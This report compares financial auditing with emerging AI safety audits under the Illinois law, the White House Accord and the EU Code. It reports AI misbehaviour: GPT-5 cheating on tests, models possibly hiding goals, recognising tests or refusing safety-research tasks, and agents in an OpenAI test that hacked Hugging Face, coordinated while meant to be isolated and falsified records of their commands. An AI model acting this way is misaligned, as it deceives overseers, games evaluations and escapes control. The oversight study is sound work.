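That happened on a large scale in 2021 with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money from investors to buy a private business. SEC staff issued guidance on how SPACs should account for warrants, which give investors the right to buy shares later at a set price. More than 1,000 SPAC-related restatements followed that year, compared with 13 in 2025. Separate acts of carelessness are unlikely to explain so many faulty audits. Auditors may all have misread the same rule, which would be a failure of the profession more than of any one audit.

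An audit can also be inadequate when the accounts are right, as with some deficiencies found in inspections. The PCAOB's *AS 2901* applies when auditors realize after signing that they left out a necessary procedure, but nothing suggests the accounts are wrong. A new version, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, also covers deficiencies in audits of internal control.

An investor judging an auditor after a restatement should ask whether the required audit work would have exposed the error. An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank, so a restatement that removes a large invented balance is much stronger evidence against the auditor than one that changes how a warrant is classified. Who found the error, and how, also matters. ADM found its later errors because it had improved its controls, so a restatement can be a sign that a company has started checking its accounts more carefully.

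A low restatement rate is also weak evidence that accounts are accurate. An error leads to a reissuance only if someone finds it and the company accepts that it was material. Suppose 90 of 1,000 companies have materially wrong accounts and a third of those companies reissue them, giving a rate of 3%. If the number of companies with wrong accounts rises to 100 but only a fifth reissue them, the rate falls to 2% even though the accounts have got worse. A fall in the number of restatements is even harder to interpret, because there are fewer listed companies than there used to be.

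### Estimating undetected fraud

The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients, about a fifth of large US listed companies, to find new auditors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this change to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. After Enron, the new auditors had strong reasons to look for problems they might otherwise be blamed for, and journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's clients for the next scandal.

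The researchers looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when this scrutiny started. They compared how often such frauds came to light among former Andersen clients and among other companies, and made two assumptions:

- Fraud had been equally common in both groups.
- The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients.

If both are true, the rate among former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud, and the rate among other companies is the part that normally comes to light:

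share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third. The actual result depended on how the researchers defined fraud:

| Measure | Share normally detected |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
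| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 52% |

Their best estimate, based on the first two measures, is that only a third of frauds are detected (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). From this they estimate that 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (7% to 14%) and 41% were misreporting their accounts in some way.

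#### How strong are the assumptions?

Andersen's reputation makes the first assumption look doubtful. If its clients were more dishonest, more frauds would have come to light among them even without extra scrutiny, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000, using known frauds and statistical warning signs in the accounts, and found no evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because auditors had exposed fraud at only about 2% of companies in each group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

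The second assumption is certainly too strong, since some frauds must have survived even this scrutiny. That makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low, as would extra scrutiny of other companies after Enron, so Dyck and colleagues present their result as a minimum. But the estimate could also be too high, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting borderline judgements that an ordinary auditor would have accepted.

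The estimate also depends on the measure of fraud. The researchers relied on the two measures with the lowest detection rates because new auditors were most likely to find accounting problems. With the 47% detection rate for all securities fraud, their estimate of the share of companies committing fraud would fall from 10% to about 7%. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues had estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The exact figures are uncertain, but every version implies that a large share of fraud stays hidden.

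The estimate also helps in judging whether more searching would be worth the cost. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost investors $254 billion in 2004 and that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost $19.9 billion a year. On these figures, the act would pay for itself if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud by one percentage point. The calculation relies on other researchers' estimates of how much value each fraud destroys, which are also uncertain.

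Neither the 10% nor the 41% measures the share of clean opinions that were wrong. The 10%, like the researchers' earlier count of who exposed frauds, covers alleged frauds, some of which had nothing to do with accounting. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that its revenue depended on illegal price fixing. The 41% is based on restatements, many of which corrected errors that were not material.

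## Audits that laws and agreements ask of AI developers

Financial auditors have a law that requires the audit, an accounting framework to judge the figures by, and standards for doing the work. AI safety auditors will soon have a law that requires audits, but no comparable framework or standards. Illinois requires yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House to bring in outside auditors. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House agreement defines how safe a developer has to be to pass.

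### The Illinois audit law

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois largely modelled it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose their safety practices but not to hire an auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

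Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first meets both conditions if that is later.

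#### What the auditor examines

Under Section 10, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and it normally sends the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally.

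The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15 and the protection of whistleblowers is in Section 20, so an auditor who follows the text would not have to check either. Another passage lets developers comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, but only if that regime requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, so the legislators may have thought that their own audit covered incident reports too.

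Section 10 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, or about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Read literally, the prohibition brings the developer's public claims about safety into the audit, because the auditor reports on compliance with Section 10. But the Act does not specify how thoroughly the auditor must check these claims. An auditor might compare every claim in a system card with the underlying test results, or only check that someone at the company approves such claims before publication.

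The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge of them and given those people enough authority. This assessment resembles the audit of internal control at a large public company, but the Illinois Act has no equivalent of a material weakness, which would require the auditor to give an adverse opinion.

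#### Who writes the criteria

The developer writes many of the criteria for its own audit. Its framework has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices plan a biological attack. One has promised to hold back any model that raises the novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, and the other has set its limit at 40. Both find an increase of 25 points. If the first holds its model back and the second releases its model, an auditor could properly report that both complied. A company preparing accounts also has choices, but it cannot decide for itself how much debt is too little to mention.

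The penalties may also encourage developers to promise less, since one that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But for a company with revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is perhaps too little to change much. Publication gives developers a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival developers can compare the frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

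#### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

The Act requires the auditor to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a particular set of standards, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues for audits of financial statements outside the PCAOB's remit. Some of their principles would suit any audit, such as planning the work around the main risks and gathering enough evidence, but many of the detailed rules would not. For example, an inventory count has no obvious counterpart in a test of whether a model can write malware.

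The AICPA's attestation standards would fit better, because accountants use them to examine claims about subjects other than accounts. But those standards require suitable criteria for judging the claim, so the auditor would end up using the framework that the developer wrote.

If the phrase instead means standards that AI auditors generally accept, few exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". The Act does not appoint anyone to write such standards. The industry may agree on some by 2028, but until then two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the requirement.

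The missing standards came up before the bill passed. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader and later a co-sponsor of the bill, saw nothing in an early version to stop his next-door neighbor from acting as the auditor. Legislators then added rules on who could do the work. TechNet, a technology lobby group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection is fair, though TechNet's members have an obvious interest in avoiding audits.

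The Act also doesn't specify a level of assurance. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither term. Auditors of accounts can rely on court rulings about what is material to a reasonable investor. For a safety framework, it is unclear whose decisions a deviation would have to affect to count as material. The auditor must explain in the report its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so a careful reader may be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

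#### Access and independence

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The Act does not mention staff interviews or direct tests of a model, although an auditor could argue that it needs them.

To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for material that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they could leave the auditor with few records of the evidence. The Act does not set up an inspector for these audits, and if most of the evidence stayed on the developer's premises, nobody could inspect an Illinois audit the way the PCAOB inspects financial audits.

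Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in a financial audit. The Act does not require rotation, does not expressly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services, and does not make independent directors responsible for appointing the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring the right specialists.

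#### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it. Under the Act, freedom-of-information requests don't cover any unredacted copies that state officials hold, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

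Under the Illinois Act, the audited developer makes the first decision about which of the auditor's criticisms are too sensitive to publish. In a financial audit, the client cannot remove criticism from the auditor's report, and investors read the same version as everyone else. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation of the Act, so a customer who relied on a careless audit would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

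### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, has no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

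1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
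4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal and external reviewers and oversees the response.

The arrangement looks much like financial reporting at a US public company, with its internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditor and audit committee. But the outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), and the company decides how they are intended to operate.

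A control can work as intended and still be too weak. Suppose a developer's monitoring system is meant to review 1% of the sessions in which AI agents use outside computers, and it does, but nobody looks at the other 99%. For this reason, auditors of financial controls test a control's design as well as its operation. At Macy's, the weakness was in the design. An auditor under the Accord could criticize a control's design, but the wording does not require it.

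The wording also doesn't specify what kind of examination the third layer requires. An evaluator might spend two weeks trying to make a model misbehave, while an auditor might read records of how the company responds when its own staff find misbehavior. A company could meet the commitment with either method, although they examine different things. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish them, so the public could learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor concluded.

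#### The first deadlines

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates for the first steps. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

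On this timetable, each company hires its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to test against. Starting early can give the auditor time to learn how the company works, but an auditor that advises on the standards in January and tests compliance with them in March is partly checking its own work. The White House statement also gives the auditor the task of monitoring model safety. If that means watching models from day to day, the auditor becomes one of the company's controls, and someone else would have to assess its monitoring.

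#### Objections from audit firms

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who may conduct assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favorable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work. Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably meet such requirements more easily than a new competitor.

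The commercial motive is just as plain in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that the site tags with the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN. The commentary calls for rules on auditors partly to protect those who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't".

The argument could be right despite that motive. In Gujarat, plants paid too little for a proper audit, and honest auditors would have lost money at that price. But qualification requirements can also keep out capable newcomers, and Desai herself accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically competent to assess every part of an AI system. If experienced audit firms wrote the requirements, they might favor accreditation over the ability to find a dangerous flaw in a model.

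National Law Review argues that if a regulator tried to prescribe every technical safeguard, its rules could soon be obsolete. This is a good reason to let auditors adapt their tests as models change. It is a much weaker reason to leave the rules on independence and the publication of results unsettled, because the problems there are old and do not depend on how the models work.

Some standards already exist for narrower purposes. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a technology company's controls over customers' data, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly tests of AI agents. The offering may help a business decide whether to buy an agent, but the question in Illinois is whether a developer is managing catastrophic risk.

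A developer could not use the Accord to avoid the Illinois audit. A federal substitute must set standards for reporting serious incidents and require equivalent third-party audits, and the Accord's four layers do not include incident reports. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal law that codified them could replace the Illinois audit if its requirements were at least equivalent.

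### California and the European Union

Two California bills introduced in 2025, AB 1405 and SB 813, addressed matters that the Illinois Act leaves open. As introduced, AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Under SB 813, as introduced, private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This defence would give developers a stronger reason to seek certification than a small fine does, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The rigour of certification would therefore depend heavily on how closely the attorney general supervised the certifiers.

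The European Union relies more on tests of the models themselves. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models.

Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic while evaluators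 are scarce, but a developer that sets demanding terms might attract few applicants.

The evaluators test how a model behaves and do not have to give an opinion on whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Their reports go to the EU's AI Office as part of the developer's report on the model. The Code calls for a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Act goes further than the Code by letting the European Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it cannot get enough information from the developer's documents. As in the reformed Gujarat system, the company under examination would not choose the examiner. The Commission can also fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the maximum fine in Illinois.

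### The four AI Assurance Levels

None of these arrangements gives readers a standard way to tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their paper has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every part of it. Several work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for AIUC, so they too have an interest in the growth of auditing.

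| Level | Evidence and scope | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the developer's information and mainly covers a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
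| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ mostly in what the auditor takes on trust. Suppose an evaluator tests a model over the internet and finds that it refuses to help with a cyberattack. The developer states that customers get the same model with the same safeguards. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably accept that statement. At a higher level, the auditor would want to compare the tested version with the one customers use, and to check whether the developer was running other versions it had not mentioned. To rule out deception, the auditor would need evidence the developer could not have staged, perhaps including records of what the developer's computers had been doing.

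Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Some information may be too sensitive to hand over, so they suggest showing it to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarize it. An auditor who relied on an AI summary would have to establish that it was accurate.

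#### Comparison with limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants can give limited or reasonable assurance on the same accounts, depending on how much work they do. The AI levels also differ in what is audited, from one system at the lowest level to the whole company at higher levels. AAL-1 is like limited assurance in that both rely on what the company tells the auditor. But an AAL-1 evaluator may test one model very thoroughly, whereas a reviewer of quarterly accounts mostly asks questions.

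The top level requires an auditor to rule out material deception, which the accounting profession has not learned to do. A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which leaves some risk that the auditor will miss a material fraud, as happened at Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues do not claim that anyone can meet the top level yet, and they recommend research and early trials to make it possible.

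The argument for asking more of AI auditors than of financial auditors, even though their profession is newer, is that investors can recover some of their money after an accounting fraud, while nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills many people. The main objections are cost and delay. A developer that had to wait for AAL-4 could not release anything now, which is presumably why Brundage and colleagues recommend the two lower levels first.

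#### What the proposal borrows from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues take several ideas from financial auditing. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They would require waiting periods when people move between developers and audit firms, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They answer developers' worries about secrecy by noting that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors under strict terms.

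An AI equivalent of the PCAOB would not be enough by itself, because it could weaken quickly if a government lost interest in it. The PCAOB's new enforcement cases fell sharply after its leadership changed in 2025.

The proposal departs from the accounting model in other respects. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also argues that auditors should be able to set the criteria instead of just confirming that a company has met its own. This would deal with the main weakness of the Illinois and White House arrangements, but it would give private auditors considerable power over how safe a model has to be. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements would then be harder to answer, unless a public body approved the criteria.

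Brundage and colleagues depart most from financial auditing in how long a finding stays valid. A clean opinion on last year's accounts stays valid unless someone finds an error, because the year is over, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards the day after the auditor leaves. They therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the models and extra reviews after a major release or incident.

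The Illinois Act requires an audit only once a year and does not tie it to the release of a new model. If a developer released a model in February and replaced it in October, an auditor arriving in December would be examining records of a model no longer in use. The Act would allow a developer to buy continuous monitoring or an audit at AAL-2. But a developer could also comply by buying a cheaper audit that relied largely on the developer's own statements, as long as the auditor met the Act's loosely worded requirements.

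## What outside reviewers of AI developers have checked

The first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028, but outsiders have been testing AI models and reviewing developers' safety claims since at least 2023, mostly by agreement with the developers. None of the main published reviews is a full audit. The table lists the closest accounting equivalent of each review.

| Review | Subject | Closest match in accounting |
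|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | The risk from a model | A test, with no opinion on a developer's statement |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | A model's behavior | The same |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic's written claims that risks are very low | A limited review |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | A special investigation, like KPMG's at Wirecard |
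| METR's assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Nearest to an audit in access, but with much of the evidence withheld |

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, did most of this work. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for the work, though developers give it free access to their models. METR therefore has no fee to lose if it criticizes a developer, but it needs the developer's goodwill to get access again.

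### Testing GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed how much risk of catastrophic loss of control the model, or others likely to follow soon, might pose. It measured what GPT-5 could do and used AI to review the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also revealed many instances of the model cheating.

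METR ran these tests itself, but interpreting the results depended on knowing how OpenAI had trained the model. If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever it writes about deceiving its testers, the model might stop deceiving them or might only stop writing about it. A tester who reads the model's reasoning can't tell which happened, and may not know there is a problem unless the developer mentions the penalty.

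METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. The checklist resembles a management representation letter, but METR had to rely on some of the answers because it had no test that could replace them.

The public cannot read the answers. METR's Lucas Sato wrote in an online comment that the published evaluation left out details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He added that these omissions did not affect the conclusions.

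Later evaluations also relied on what OpenAI told METR. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against underestimating the model depended on specific assurances from OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published about that evaluation.

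In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR formed its own view of the risk and did not give an opinion on a statement by OpenAI. If OpenAI had also published a claim about its safeguards or conduct, METR's results would not have supported it.

### Testing by governments

Government institutes also test models. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its UK counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that June and shared the results with the US institute.

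A later example shows the difference between testing a model and checking a company's statement about it. AISI tested some of Anthropic's models and found that they often refused to help with tasks related to AI safety research, a finding that did not depend on anything Anthropic had said. In 2026 Anthropic claimed that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused such tasks much less often. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined that claim. METR first objected that Anthropic had not analyzed why the refusals had fallen, then dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause.

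AISI's kind of evidence is stronger on what a model did in a test, because the tester sees the result directly. METR's review could cover things that no test of the finished model would reveal, such as the reason for the change, but it had to rely more on Anthropic.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model helping to write Anthropic's software might leave a hidden flaw for a future model to exploit. Anthropic asked METR for a public opinion on the report, so this arrangement was more like a financial audit than the GPT-5 evaluation was.

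The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic shared a draft on 20 August, and METR gave its opinion on the version of 26 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what it received:

- the full report, including the passages that Anthropic planned to redact
- a draft critique of the report by an internal Anthropic team
- sample data from Anthropic's own tests of the models' behavior
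- the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds
- answers to an assurance checklist and to follow-up questions, some of them in calls with staff.

METR already had its own measurements of the models' abilities, but for this review it mostly read and questioned Anthropic's evidence. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on examples of model misbehavior that METR had collected. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided against this because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

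#### What the questions changed

Anthropic revised parts of the report after a question from METR. It had indicated on the checklist that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and a model trained under such pressure might have learned to leave some motives out of what it wrote.

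METR learned less from trying to check the answers with employees. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR arrange private interviews with them and with other staff, but METR completed only one interview before it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. For example, if one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, a single randomly chosen interview would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance.

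METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between the two models, so METR took an important part of the case on trust.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. METR considered the redactions in Anthropic's own report reasonable. METR had found 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of that report. After Anthropic revised it, METR's published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. Financial auditors also get many mistakes corrected before they sign, but their reports do not normally give the number.

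METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without stating them in its reasoning, and might recognize tests without revealing it. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

#### Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared all five passages it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the redactions were justified, though it would have published some information from one of them. It reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews and an explanation of the differences.

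METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was "uncertain" about a supporting claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of misbehavior that the tests had missed, and it thought the model could probably recognize artificial test scenarios. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees.

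Anthropic's private answers sometimes made METR more confident and sometimes less. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that people had done a basic check of those, and METR became less concerned. Anthropic also disclosed problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could do suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably less capable of this than reported. This was reassuring about the model but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

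#### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's most critical review, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI might speed up AI research by a substantial and dangerous amount well before it could automate all of that research.

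METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

METR had used similar reasoning in its sabotage review, writing that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is a sensible way to estimate risk, but such evidence arrives only after release, so a review that depends on it cannot help anyone decide whether to release the model. Weeks without an incident are also weak evidence against sabotage that a model has hidden well or is saving for later.

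METR's reviews are closest to limited assurance because they consisted mostly of reading documents and asking questions. But METR wrote that it agreed with Anthropic, which sounds more like an audit opinion than the usual limited assurance wording, "nothing came to our attention". METR's long lists of disagreements and unverified points largely make up for this, provided that people read them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

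In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

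The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they concealed anything, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

The investigation's scope excluded several important questions: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI was also writing its own report. The investigators neither saw that report before publication nor checked its claims, so their work is not an opinion on OpenAI's account of the incident.

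#### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set would have excluded any agent that took part without leaving those signs. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

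They then tested whether the set was complete. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files for each other in a shared system. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. Using one record to look for gaps in another is audit work, and an auditor could have done the same at Macy's by starting from the delivery companies' bills. The main weakness is that both sets of records came from OpenAI.

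#### What they could not examine

The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR considers this kind of access necessary for a thorough investigation, because investigators need to see whether a model repeats its behavior in similar situations. They would also need to search the training data for earlier signs of the behavior.

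In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had interfered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one it ran. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

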